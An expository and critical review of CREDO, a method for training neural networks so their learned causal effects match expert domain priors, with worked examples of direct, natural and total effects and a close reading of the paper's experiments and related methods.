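# Vineeth N Balasubramanian and co-authors on training neural networks to match known causal effects

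## What a network's learned causal effect is

Vineeth N Balasubramanian works on deep learning, computer vision and explainable AI. He is a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad, currently on leave at Microsoft Research India. In *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2022), he and co-authors Sai Srinivas Kancheti, Abbavaram Gowtham Reddy and Amit Sharma set out to train neural networks so that each input's effect on the prediction agrees with what experts already know.

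A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Ordinary training tunes those numbers only to bring the function's outputs close to the outcomes in a data set. But data sets contain both causal relationships and mere correlations, and both help prediction. Kancheti and colleagues give the example of body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Other things being equal, eating more raises a person's BMI. But if the data come from fit runners who eat a lot, high calorie intake goes with low BMI, and a network can learn that calories lower BMI. The network may predict other runners' BMI very well, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how eating an extra 500 calories a day would affect their own.

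An invented example shows how a network can predict BMI accurately and still get the effect of calories wrong. Let c be daily calories, in hundreds above some norm, and r weekly hours of running, and let the true law be BMI = 24 + 0.5c − r. If every weekly hour of running goes with exactly 100 extra calories a day, then c = r throughout the data and BMI = 24 − 0.5c. A network whose only input is calories will get the sign of their effect wrong. Adding running as a second input doesn't fix this, because any two weights that sum to −0.5 fit the data perfectly. These include the true pair (0.5 for calories, −1 for running) and the pair (−0.5, 0), in which calories lower BMI and running has no effect. Calories and running are never perfectly correlated in real data, but the stronger the correlation, the smaller the difference in accuracy between the two pairs.

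### The outcome and the prediction

Y is the real outcome, such as a person's BMI, and Ŷ is the network's prediction of it. The true effect of a variable is the change in Y that would follow if someone intervened to change that variable. The learned causal effect is the average change in Ŷ when someone changes the corresponding input of the network.

An input can cause the prediction Ŷ without causing the outcome Y. If a network diagnoses infection from body temperature, entering a higher temperature raises the predicted probability of infection, even though infection causes fever and not the reverse. The same goes for race in a model of loan repayment. If race correlates with repayment in the records, training may well give it some weight, and changing that one entry then changes the score. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use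 different symbols for the true features of an object and the numbers entered into the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but keeping them separate lets one change the numbers while the true features stay the same.

### A network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable's value in terms of its causes and unobserved noise. An intervention on a variable T, written do(T = t), replaces T's equation with the constant t and leaves the other equations unchanged.

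A neural network already has this form, because each neuron computes its value from the neurons in the previous layer by a fixed equation. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper that Balasubramanian co-wrote, makes the correspondence formal and then simplifies it by substituting each hidden layer's equations into the next. The result is a single equation Ŷ = f(x₁, …, x_k), where the x's are the inputs. Anyone with a copy of the network has f exactly, which is unusual in causal inference. An epidemiologist, for example, has to estimate the equation that links diet to weight.

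How one uses f to measure an input's effect still matters, because setting an input differs from observing it. In a minimal example from Janzing and colleagues, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the second input does nothing, and the data contain only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. The average output is 1 among records where x₂ is 1 and 0 among records where x₂ is 0, so x₂ seems to determine the output. If one instead sets x₂ and lets x₁ vary as it does in the data, the average output is ½ whether x₂ is 0 or 1, and the effect is correctly zero. Janzing and colleagues used the example to argue against the theoretical justification of SHAP, a popular software package for attribution, which means assigning credit for an output to the inputs.

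Reading the network this way also disposes of hidden confounding, the standing worry of causal research. A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In the BMI data, a person's general fitness could be one, since it may drive both appetite and weight, and if nobody recorded it the true effect of calories on Y may be impossible to recover. For Ŷ the problem disappears. The function f has no arguments except the inputs, so fitness can reach the prediction only by way of inputs that are all on record. With three inputs, the average prediction under an intervention on the first is

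E[Ŷ | do(x₁ = α)] = ∫ f(α, x₂, x₃) p(x₂, x₃) dx₂ dx₃

and the hidden cause appears nowhere in it.

This holds only for hidden common causes. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) uses "confounder" for inputs that influence both other inputs and the output, and a network can have many of those. They don't bias the estimate if one averages over them as the formula does, instead of comparing records with high and low values of x₁. Even an unbiased estimate of the effect on Ŷ is not evidence about the effect on Y. For example, a network trained on the runners has a well-defined learned effect of calories, but that effect has the wrong sign.

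### How the 2019 method measures it

The obvious way to compute E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = α)] is to set input i to α in every record, run the network on each record and average the outputs. With n records, this takes n runs for every value of α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead use an approximation that needs only the means and covariances of the inputs, which need to be computed only once.

First, form a vector μ with α in place i and every other input at its data mean. Next, expand f around μ to second order, which expresses the output near μ through its value, its slopes and its curvature there. Then average over the data. The slope terms vanish, because deviations from a mean average out to zero, and this remains:

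E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H · C)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ. C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with row i and column i set to zero because input i is fixed at α and so doesn't vary. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which here equals the sum of the second derivatives, each multiplied by the matching covariance.

The correction term can be large. Suppose f = x₁x₂², where x₂ has mean m and variance s², and x₁ is set to α. The value of f at the means is αm². The only nonzero entry of C is s² and the matching second derivative is 2α, so the correction term is half their product, αs². The total, α(m² + s²), is the exact expected value of f in this case, and using the means alone would have missed the αs².

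The average causal effect (ACE) is this quantity minus a baseline:

ACE(α) = E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of the first term as α varies evenly over the input's range. An ACE of zero at one value of the input therefore means only that the first term at that value equals its average. The input has no average effect when its ACE is zero at every value. To get a full curve, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute the first term at several values and fit a polynomial to the results. On the Iris data set of flower measurements, the curves show that small petals favour classification as setosa, medium ones versicolor and large ones virginica, in line with the thresholds of a separately trained decision tree. For large networks they avoid computing the full Hessian, which cut the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds on a network for handwritten digits.

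The derivation assumes that f is smooth, but the Iris network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Before the output function, such a network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Any curvature in the correction term comes from the output function, and if that function is linear, the method reduces to f(μ). The agreement with the decision tree is therefore rather weak support for the formula as a whole.

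A second experiment in the 2019 paper is more telling, because it catches a learned effect departing from the way the data were made. The team generated sequences of numbers in which the first three centre on 1 for one class and on −1 for the other, and everything after that is noise. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, reached 98.94% accuracy. The method gave the third number an effect of zero, which looks like a mistake, and integrated gradients, a rival that averages the network's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one, gave it about 0.2. So the team replaced the numbers with noise, one at a time, in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9, and the third none. The third number was informative about the class and had no influence on the network. (The second got a positive score for its nine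 changes, so the test supports the zero better than it supports the sizes of the other scores.)

The method can set row i and column i of C to zero and leave the rest of C unchanged only if setting input i does not change the other inputs. Its main assumption is therefore that inputs do not cause one another, though they may share a hidden common cause. The paper defends this assumption with the example of images, where painting over one patch need not change the neighbouring pixels. In *Causal Perspectives in Explaining Neural Network Models*, slides for a May 2022 workshop talk, Balasubramanian (2022) calls the setting "often valid".

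The assumption that changing one input leaves the others unchanged holds inside the computer, where typing a new number into one slot does nothing to the other slots. For Janzing and colleagues, that is all the question requires. But the assumption often fails for the real-world quantities that the inputs represent. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Balasubramanian's group, considers a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status influences education, and both influence job role. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so the 2019 method can find only the direct effect of status on income, not the effects that pass through education and job role. Ignoring such links can also produce false causes. In a case study in *Computing Actual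 Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026), treating the inputs as independent inflated the number of reported causes, and 14.9% of those were spurious under the paper's model of how the inputs depend on one another.

### Direct, natural and total effects

When inputs can influence one another, "the effect of T" is ambiguous, and the 2022 paper uses three versions of it. It explains them with the example of a weight-loss drug trial. If people on the drug are more likely to join a gym, and the gym also helps them lose weight, then gym membership is a mediator, a variable through which the drug affects the outcome.

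Write Y(t, z) for the outcome when someone sets the drug to t and membership to z, Z(t) for the membership a person would choose under drug status t, Y(t) for the outcome when membership follows that choice, and t₀ for no drug. The definitions go back to Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. To put figures on them, let the kilograms lost be T + 2Z + 2TZ, with T and Z equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let 20% of people join a gym without the drug and 60% with it, and let half the participants get the drug, so that 40% are members overall. (These figures are invented.)

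| Effect | Formula | Gym membership | Kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct | E[Y(t, z)] − E[Y(t₀, z)], averaged over z | the same fixed value in both arms | 1.8 |
| Natural direct | E[Y(t, Z(t₀))] − E[Y(t₀)] | whatever each person would choose without the drug | 1.4 |
| Total | E[Y(t)] − E[Y(t₀)] | free to respond to the drug | 3.0 |

The controlled effect is 1 kilogram for people without a gym membership and 3 kilograms for members, and weighting these by 60% and 40% gives 1.8 kilograms. The two direct effects differ only because the drug works better with exercise, which the term 2TZ represents. Without that term, both effects would equal 1 kilogram.

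Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works for that patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug. Its controlled direct effect is nonzero when aspirin is fixed at a positive dose. The controlled effect is useful to someone who can prescribe the aspirin, and the natural effect to someone who wants to know what the drug would do if it no longer led people to take aspirin.

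Replacing Y with Ŷ gives the learned versions of these effects. The network is enough for the controlled direct effect, because one changes a single input and holds the rest fixed. The other two also require Z(t), the way gym membership responds to the drug. This is a fact about people that the network lacks, so it has to come from data or an expert. Pearl notes that the natural direct effect generally requires observing the same person both with and without treatment, which trials can rarely do. A network is easier to study in this respect, because one can run it on the same record as often as one likes.

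### Domain priors

A domain prior is a property of an input's true effect on Y, supplied by an expert. It can be a shape with no numbers. Kancheti and colleagues mention a zero effect for race, where fairness requires it, and diminishing returns, where the outcome rises with the input but more and more slowly. Health research has U-shaped curves, where risk is high at both extremes and lowest in between, and J-shaped curves, where risk dips slightly and then climbs well above its starting level. Kancheti and colleagues' training method, CREDO, penalizes the network when its learned effect departs from such a prior.

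An expert who supplies a prior also has to choose which of the three effects it describes. Pearl points out that the legal test for discrimination in hiring is whether race or sex influences the decision directly, regardless of any influence through the applicant's qualifications. A zero prior on the direct effect fits that standard, while a zero prior on the total effect would be much stricter. Similarly, Reddy and colleagues hold that socioeconomic status should have no direct effect on predicted income but may have an indirect one through education and job role. For BMI, the natural prior on the direct effect of calories is a rising curve with the amount of running held fixed, which is compatible with runners who eat a lot and stay thin.

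## How CREDO trains a network to match a prior

CREDO (Causal REgularization using Domain priOrs) adds its penalty, or regularizer, to ordinary training for accuracy, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM).

In the invented data on runners, any weights for calories and running that sum to −0.5 fit equally well, so ERM alone cannot distinguish the true pair (0.5, −1) from (−0.5, 0). If an expert adds that 100 extra calories a day raise BMI by 0.5 with running held fixed, only the true pair fits the data and matches this prior. The penalty does not reduce accuracy here, because it only affects the choice among networks that predict equally well.

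For the same reason, a network can match a wrong prior and still be accurate. If an expert says 2 instead of 0.5, training produces the pair (2, −2.5), which fits the runners just as well. Kancheti and colleagues assume that the prior is correct because it comes from an expert, and they leave checking it to future work.

### Matching slopes instead of effects

CREDO compares the slope of the learned effect with the slope of the prior, rather than the effects themselves. Kancheti and colleagues give three reasons. First, experts often know the shape of an effect, or how much the outcome changes, without knowing its absolute level, and adding a constant to the curve doesn't change its slope. Second, the average prediction under an intervention has no closed-form formula, so recomputing it at every training step would be slow, while the slope at a data point is quick to compute. Third, an effect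 is defined relative to a baseline value t₀ that someone has to choose, but the slope is the same for any baseline.

Three propositions connect the slopes to the effects. Let T be the input that has a prior, Z its mediators and W all the other inputs, and let Ŷ(t, z, w) be the network's output. Z(t) again means the values the mediators take when someone sets T to t. Proposition 4.2 concerns the average controlled direct effect (ACDE). Its slope at t equals the average slope of the output with respect to T when T is t:

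∂ACDE(t)/∂t = E[∂Ŷ(t, Z, W)/∂t]

The proof, which Kancheti and colleagues also give in slides, starts from the definition ACDE(t) = E[Ŷ(t, Z, W)] − E[Ŷ(t₀, Z, W)]. The second term doesn't contain t, so its derivative is zero. Moving the derivative inside the average in the first term gives the right-hand side. For a finite data set, this step works wherever the network has a derivative, because the average is a finite sum. The proposition holds for higher derivatives too, but CREDO uses only the first.

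Proposition 4.4 is the counterpart for the average natural direct effect (ANDE), with the mediators at their baseline values:

∂ANDE(t)/∂t = E[∂Ŷ(t, Z(t₀), W)/∂t]

In the drug trial, suppose a network has learned the formula T + 2Z + 2TZ exactly, and T is a dose that can vary continuously. The slope with respect to T is then 1 + 2Z. The controlled direct effect is the average of this slope over the actual memberships (40% of people), which is 1.8. The natural direct effect is the average over the memberships people would choose without the drug (20%), which is 1.4.

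Proposition 4.6 covers the average total causal effect (ATCE), where the mediators respond to T:

dATCE(t)/dt = E[dŶ(t, Z(t), W)/dt]

The d in place of ∂ marks a total derivative, which includes the change in Ŷ that comes through the mediators as well as the direct change.

The natural and total effects can't be computed from the network alone. Someone has to specify which inputs are mediators, because several causal graphs can fit the same data and imply different effects. The calculation also depends on how the mediators respond to T, and learning this from data requires that no hidden common cause affects both T and its mediators. If motivated people were more likely both to take the drug and to join a gym, the data would exaggerate the drug's effect on gym membership. Hidden confounding can therefore bias the natural and total effects, though not the direct effect on Ŷ.

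A further assumption is positivity, which means that every combination of input values has some chance of occurring. The averages above pair each value of T with every person's Z and W, so they can combine a runner's calories with a sedentary person's exercise. The network will return an output for that combination even if no such person exists, but then no data support the output.

### The penalty

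CREDO trains the network to minimize ERM + λ₁R, where λ₁ sets the weight of the prior relative to accuracy and

R = (1/N) Σ max{0, ‖∇f ⊙ M − δG‖₁ − ε}

The sum runs over the N training records, and the symbols have these meanings:

- ∇f is the table of the network's slopes at a record, with one row per output and one column per input.
- M is a table of the same size, with 1 where the expert has supplied a prior and 0 elsewhere.
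- ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry, so ∇f ⊙ M keeps only the slopes that have a prior.
- δG holds the slopes the prior calls for at that record, and zeros elsewhere.
- ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of all the entries.
- ε is a margin of error within which the penalty is zero.

For one record and one prior, if the network's slope is 1.4, the prior's slope is 2 and the margin ε is 0.1, the gap is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.5. If the network's slope were 1.95, the gap would be 0.05, which is inside the margin, so the penalty would be zero. With several priors, the margin applies to the sum of the gaps, so two gaps of 0.06 would together exceed a margin of 0.1.

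Without M, the penalty would push the effect of every input without a prior towards zero. Where the prior is zero, the penalty reduces to one that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017.

Lowering R requires calculating how the slopes change with the weights, so training differentiates the network twice, first with respect to the inputs and then with respect to the weights. For classifiers, Kancheti and colleagues use the slopes of the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. A straight-line prior on a logit is therefore an S-shaped curve in probability. Their networks use ReLU units, which make the logits piecewise linear, so a network can only approximate a U-shaped prior with straight segments.

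The algorithm goes through the records one at a time. For each prior, it looks up the prior's slope at the record's value of the relevant input, enters it in δG and sets the matching entry of M to 1. The kind of effect determines which network slope it compares with the prior's. For a controlled direct effect, the algorithm takes the slope at the unmodified record. For a natural direct effect, it first replaces the mediators with the values they would have had at baseline. For a total effect, it computes the total derivative.

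### Total effects and the mediator equations

The total derivative adds the slope with respect to T to one term for each mediator. Each term multiplies the output's slope with respect to that mediator by the rate at which the mediator changes with T:

dŶ/dt = ∂Ŷ/∂t + Σ (∂Ŷ/∂Zₗ)(dZₗ/dt)

Every slope of Ŷ can be computed from the network, but the rates dZₗ/dt can't, because an ordinary network has no connections between its inputs. Kancheti and colleagues get these rates by fitting separate linear regressions that predict the mediators. They use the regressions only to compute the penalty, not as part of the network.

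One of their synthetic data sets shows how much the choice of effect matters. Its equations are:

Z = −2W + noise  
X = 0.5Z + noise  
Y = 2X + Z + W + noise

Here W is the input of interest, and Z and X are its mediators. Raising W by 1 with Z and X held fixed raises Y by 1, so the direct effect is +1. If Z and X can respond, the same increase in W also lowers Z by 2, which lowers Y by 2. The fall in Z lowers X by 1, which lowers Y by another 2. The total effect is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3.

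The rates have to account for the whole chain. W doesn't appear in the equation for X, so someone who used that equation alone would enter a rate of zero and get a total of −1.

One expert can therefore say that W raises Y, referring to the direct effect, while another says that W lowers Y, referring to the total effect, and both can be right. The network learns the wrong effects if a trainer enters one as the other. If the trainer enters +1 as the total effect, and the network's weights on Z and X stay at their true values, the weight on W has to rise from 1 to 5. If the trainer enters −3 as the direct effect, the total effect becomes −7.

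A correct prior on the total effect does not determine the direct effect. For example, the network Ŷ = −3W ignores Z and X but has a total effect of exactly −3. It predicts worse than the true law because it misses the noise in the mediators, so here training has to rely on ERM to get the direct effect right.

The same ambiguity matters in fairness, where a zero prior on the total effect can require a nonzero direct effect. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) considers a proxy P for a protected attribute, such as a name that indicates race. Each unit of P raises another feature X by β. The paper's solution is the predictor λ(X − βP), whose negative weight on P cancels P's influence through X. A zero prior on the direct effect would instead give P no weight and leave that influence in place.

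### From a shape to a curve

A prior such as "rising" is true of any positive slope, but the penalty needs a number at every record. Kancheti and colleagues therefore turn each shape into a formula with adjustable parameters, train with different parameter values and keep the values with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. An expert can narrow the search by naming a type of curve and a range. Otherwise they take the simplest formula that has the right shape. Their examples, with a and b positive, are these:

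| Prior | Curve | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effect | a constant | 0 |
| U-shape | at² | 2at |
| J-shape | a·exp(bt²), for t > 0 | 2abt·exp(bt²) |
| Diminishing returns | −at³ + bt² | 2bt − 3at² |

An expert who uses these formulas assumes more than the general shape of the effect. The U-shaped curve is lowest at t = 0, so the input has to be measured from the value with the lowest risk. The J-shaped curve only rises, although J-shaped curves in health research dip first. The curve for diminishing returns rises at an increasing rate until t = b/(3a) and falls after t = 2b/(3a), so it has the intended shape only between those two values, whereas a logarithm would have it everywhere.

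Choosing parameters by validation accuracy brings back the problem that the prior was meant to solve. With calories and running as inputs, every slope for calories predicts the runners' BMI equally well, so accuracy can't help choose between them. If calories are the only input, the best-fitting slope is −0.5. A search restricted to positive slopes will then pick the smallest on its list, so the size of the slope means very little and its sign comes from the expert. The search is much safer when the inputs include the other causes of the outcome and vary independently enough to separate their effects.

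### Where the penalty and the effect come apart

The propositions concern average slopes, but the penalty acts on the slope at each record. Keeping every slope within ε of the prior also keeps the average within ε, but the average can match the prior even when the individual slopes don't. Suppose a network computes f = T·S, where S is −1 or 1 equally often and independently of T. The slope with respect to T is S, which averages to zero, so T has no average direct effect and the network satisfies a zero prior in the sense of Proposition 4.2. But because the slope is 1 or −1 at every record, each record incurs a penalty of 0.9 when ε = 0.1.

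CREDO thus suppresses interactions, meaning cases where the effect of one input depends on another, and it can penalize a network that has learned the true law. In the drug trial, the direct effect is 1 kilogram without a gym membership and 3 with one. If the expert supplies the correct average, 1.8, as the prior, a network that has learned these effects incurs penalties of 0.7 and 1.1, for an average of 0.86. A network that assigns everyone an effect of 1.8 incurs no penalty, although nobody's effect is 1.8. ERM favors the network that has learned the true law, so the outcome depends on λ₁. A penalty on the average slope over records with similar values of T would follow the propositions more closely.

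The stricter version may be better for fairness. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish a predictor whose average output stays the same when someone changes the proxy from one whose output stays the same at every combination of the other features. If T in the example were a proxy for race, raising it would help half of the applicants and hurt the other half. Few people would call that fair, even though the average output doesn't change. CREDO rules out such a predictor because it applies its penalty at each record.

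The penalty can also be too weak when an input is yes/no. Suppose T is 0 or 1 and the network's output is 3T² − 2T³. The slope is 6T − 6T², which is zero at both 0 and 1, so with a zero prior the penalty is zero for every record. Yet the output is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, because it changes between the two values, where there are no data. Unlike a linear network, a flexible one can learn this kind of function, and doing so lowers the ERM loss if T helps prediction. This matters because race and sex are typical targets for a zero prior and often enter a model as yes/no inputs.

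The direct remedy is to compare the two outputs, as Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) do in *Causal Effect Regularization*, a method Sharma developed after CREDO. They run the classifier on an example and on a copy with one attribute changed, subtract the attribute's estimated effect from the difference in output, and penalize the square of the result. In the example above, with an estimated effect of zero, the penalty would be 1.

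Kumar and colleagues' method estimates the effects from data instead of taking them from an expert, so correlations in the data can distort them. In one experiment, a classifier judged the sentiment of tweets, and the attribute was the tweet author's race, which they expected to have no effect. Their two estimators gave effects of 0.01 and 0.02 when race and sentiment were uncorrelated, but 0.31 and 0.37 when the two agreed in 99% of the data. An expert could have entered zero. Even so, their classifier changed its predictions less than any rival when they altered the racial cues in a tweet, with accuracy similar to ERM's. For yes/no inputs, comparing outputs while taking the effect from an expert would combine the strengths of the two methods.

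### Putting the mediators inside the network

CREDO's mediator equations stay outside the network, so a finished model has no indirect effects of its own. In their 2023 follow-up, Reddy and colleagues add connections among the inputs, following the known causal graph. They call these connections layer 0 and the method Ante-Hoc Causal Explanations (AHCE). In the income example, socioeconomic status connects to education, and both connect to job role. AHCE also works with part of a graph, but it assumes the graph has no hidden common causes.

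Each pass through the data has two phases. In phase 1, layer 0 stays fixed while the rest of the network learns from the recorded inputs. In phase 2, only inputs without causes in the graph keep their recorded values. Layer 0 computes the others from their causes, and the whole network trains together, with an added penalty on the squared gap between computed and recorded values. Changing status in the trained network also changes education and job role. To isolate the indirect effect, one holds status at its baseline and gives the mediators the values they would take if status changed.

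Reddy and colleagues compared AHCE with CREDO on synthetic data and on datasets on fuel economy in cars (Auto-MPG), shortness of breath (Lung Cancer) and protein signalling (Sachs). The effect error below is the root mean square error of the learned total effects, averaged over inputs.

| Data | Effect error: CREDO | Effect error: AHCE | Prediction: ERM | Prediction: CREDO | Prediction: AHCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
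| Synthetic | 0.08 | 0.06 | error 0.008 | error 0.012 | error 0.010 |
| Auto-MPG | 0.10 | 0.07 | error 0.008 | error 0.016 | error 0.013 |
| Lung Cancer | 0.59 | 0.54 | 85.09% correct | 84.09% correct | 85.09% correct |
| Sachs | 1.05 | 0.22 | 81.55% correct | 81.69% correct | 81.45% correct |

The clearest evidence for the design comes from the synthetic data, where one input affects the outcome only through the other two. Removing that input's connections raised the error in its total effect from 0.04 to 0.08. AHCE's large advantage on Sachs comes mostly from two proteins, PKA and Erk, and CREDO was closer on some of the others. On Lung Cancer, the difference is well within AHCE's reported spread of 0.33. The true graph for Auto-MPG was unknown, so the team drew one from domain knowledge and used the language model GPT-3.5 to check each arrow. They then trained AHCE on that same graph,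 which makes its lead there hard to interpret.

The evidence is weaker for indirect effects, which are the reason Reddy and colleagues built AHCE. They could test these effects only on the synthetic data, where they know the true equations. AHCE roughly tied with causal Shapley values, an attribution method that uses the causal graph. AHCE's root mean square error was slightly lower (1.67 against 1.72), but its score on a second measure of the distance between curves was slightly worse (2.86 against 2.80).

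Unlike CREDO, AHCE needs no prior from the expert about any input's effect on the outcome. The expert supplies only the arrows between inputs, and AHCE doesn't push the direct effects towards a target. A network with a connection from status to education can therefore still give status a direct effect on income, which Reddy and colleagues regard as unfair. Preventing that would take a further constraint, such as CREDO's zero prior on the direct effect.

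## What the experiments found

Kancheti and colleagues tested CREDO on twelve benchmark data sets, using small ReLU networks. Four are synthetic and come from published causal models with known equations: SANGIOVESE (grape growing), MEHRA (air pollution and health), Sachs (protein signalling) and Asia (lung disease). The other eight contain real records on criminal defendants (COMPAS), cars (Auto-MPG), Boston house prices, medical spending (MEPS), law school admissions, incomes, car ratings and Titanic passengers. Nobody knows the true causal graphs for these eight, so the team used them only to test priors on the controlled direct effect.

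For each network, the team plotted the learned effect of an input as a curve and compared it with the prior's curve on three measures. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical vertical gap between the curves. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one curve and a dog the other, from start to end, without either turning back. The correlation shows whether the two curves rise and fall together, regardless of their steepness. The team also reported accuracy on test data.

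### Agreement with the priors and its cost

The SANGIOVESE task is to predict whether a grape yield is better than average. In the true equations, potassium and polyphenols have no direct effect on yield, so their prior is zero. Acidity lowers yield, so its prior is a downward-sloping line. Training with CREDO on the controlled direct effect reduced the RMSE from 0.216 to 0.000 for potassium, from 0.273 to 0.000 for polyphenols and from 0.600 to 0.064 for acidity. Accuracy fell from 82.95% to 82.60%. It was lowest, at 82.10%, with priors on the total effect.

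The paper's text reports a 16–33% improvement for acidity, but its results table shows that the RMSE fell by 89–94%, depending on the kind of effect.

ERM's curve for acidity already had a correlation of 0.997 with the prior, so ordinary training had produced the falling line and differed only in its steepness. Part of that difference may come from the units. The true equation gives the slope of the yield itself, while the network outputs a score for "better than average". The slope of that score also depends on how noisy yields are, because with less noise the same change in acidity makes the answer more certain. The results for the zero priors are more convincing because zero is the same on every scale.

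On real data, CREDO reduced the RMSE for every input in the main experiments:

| Data | Input | RMSE: ERM | RMSE: CREDO | Fréchet: ERM | Fréchet: CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | African American | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.088 | 0.025 |
| COMPAS | Asian | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.021 |
| COMPAS | Native American | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.109 | 0.025 |
| Auto-MPG | Displacement | 1.144 | 0.212 | 0.566 | 1.524 |
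| Auto-MPG | Horsepower | 1.036 | 0.081 | 6.978 | 3.908 |
| Auto-MPG | Weight | 1.780 | 0.250 | 9.453 | 5.510 |
| Boston | Crime | 0.520 | 0.145 | 0.181 | 1.951 |
| Boston | Nitric oxide | 0.165 | 0.080 | 1.265 | 0.994 |
| Boston | Number of rooms | 0.994 | 0.036 | 3.786 | 2.009 |

Accuracy fell from 67.90% to 67.09% on COMPAS, from 88.6% to 87.34% on Auto-MPG and from 88.2% to 85.3% on Boston Housing. The abstract says that CREDO works "without compromising on accuracy", yet ERM was ahead in every one of these comparisons. The losses are small in absolute terms, though. The Auto-MPG percentages fit a test set of 79 cars and the Boston ones a test set of 102 districts, so CREDO got one more car and three more districts wrong. (These counts are calculated from the published percentages.)

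The Fréchet distance got worse for displacement and for crime, but the Fréchet scores as a whole are hard to reconcile with the RMSE. When two curves cover the same input values, their Fréchet distance can't exceed the largest vertical gap between them. For the number of rooms, CREDO's Fréchet distance is 2.009 and its RMSE is 0.036. Both can be right only if the team compared the curves at about 3,000 points or more and nearly all of the error fell on one of them. The team more likely computed the two measures on different scales, so the Fréchet scores are weak evidence for or against CREDO.

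ERM learned the opposite of the prior for only one input, displacement, which is the size of a car's engine. The correlation was −0.945 under ERM and 0.977 under CREDO. However, the expert's prior may have been wrong. Cars with big engines use more fuel partly because they are heavier and more powerful. A controlled direct effect holds weight and horsepower fixed, and it is much less obvious that a bigger engine lowers mileage in that case.

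On the synthetic MEHRA data, CREDO also clearly failed to match the learned effect of latitude to the prior when the target was the natural direct effect. The main text describes the MEHRA results only as following "similar trends" to SANGIOVESE. The natural direct effect depends on an estimate of the mediators' baseline values, which adds a source of error that the controlled direct effect lacks.

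### Comparison with monotonic methods

Other methods can make a network's output rise with an input. Point-wise loss (PWL) penalizes slopes of the wrong sign, and deep lattice networks (DLN) have an architecture that prevents them. Kancheti and colleagues compared both methods with CREDO on two formulas, z = log(1 + 2x) and z = sin(x) + eʸ, with inputs between 0 and 1. CREDO came closest to the true curves. PWL's curves were almost identical to ERM's, and DLN exaggerated the effects so much that it did worse than ERM.

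CREDO had more information than PWL and DLN because it received the shape of the curve, while they could use only its direction. If ERM had already learned a rising curve, as it easily could from clean data on a rising function, PWL had nothing to penalize. The comparison therefore shows that knowing the shape helps, which is a reason to use a method that accepts shapes. It doesn't show that CREDO would do better than the other methods if they all had the same information.

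### What a low error means

On the eight real data sets, the "ground truth" is the curve that the team's own parameter search picked. CREDO was trained to match that curve, while ERM was trained without it, and the RMSE measures the distance to it. A low RMSE on real data is therefore evidence that the penalty can make a network follow a chosen curve, but not that house prices really respond to crime in that way. Only the synthetic data can show that a network has learned a true effect.

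The measurement also has a weakness that affects both kinds of data. The team used the 2019 formula, which includes a correction for curvature. If they applied it to the logits of their ReLU networks, that correction is zero almost everywhere, and the measured curve is just the output for one imaginary average record as a single input varies.

That curve can differ a lot from the average effect. Suppose a network computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ is 2 or −2 equally often. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 2 but has no effect when x₂ is −2, so the average effect is ½. The formula would give an effect of 0, because when x₂ is held at its mean of 0, the output is 0 for every x₁. Setting x₁ in every record and averaging the outputs would avoid this problem, and would take very little extra computation with data sets of this size.

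### Noisy and unfamiliar inputs

Kancheti and colleagues argue that a network with the right causal effects should cope better when its inputs change. They added random noise to the test inputs and measured accuracy again:

| Data | Noise variance | ERM | CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANGIOVESE | 0.2 | 73.15% | 73.95% |
| SANGIOVESE | 0.5 | 61.60% | 63.20% |
| SANGIOVESE | 1.0 | 55.45% | 56.00% |
| Auto-MPG | 0.2 | 86.07% | 84.80% |
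| Auto-MPG | 0.5 | 79.74% | 83.54% |
| Auto-MPG | 1.0 | 68.35% | 79.74% |

The gain of more than 11 points in the last row is the most striking number in the paper. CREDO classified 63 of the 79 test cars correctly, and ERM 54. At variance 0.5 CREDO was ahead by three cars, and at 0.2 it was behind by one. These counts are again calculated from the percentages. Because the percentages match whole numbers of cars, they probably come from a single draw of noise at each level. Repeating the draw a few hundred times would take very little computation and would show how much of the gain is due to chance in the noise, although the test set would still contain only 79 cars.

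Even a solid gain in CREDO's robustness might come from the penalty keeping the network's slopes moderate, rather than from its effects being true. A network with moderate slopes reacts less to noise whether or not its effects are true. Training a network towards false effects of similar steepness would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment compared only CREDO and ERM.

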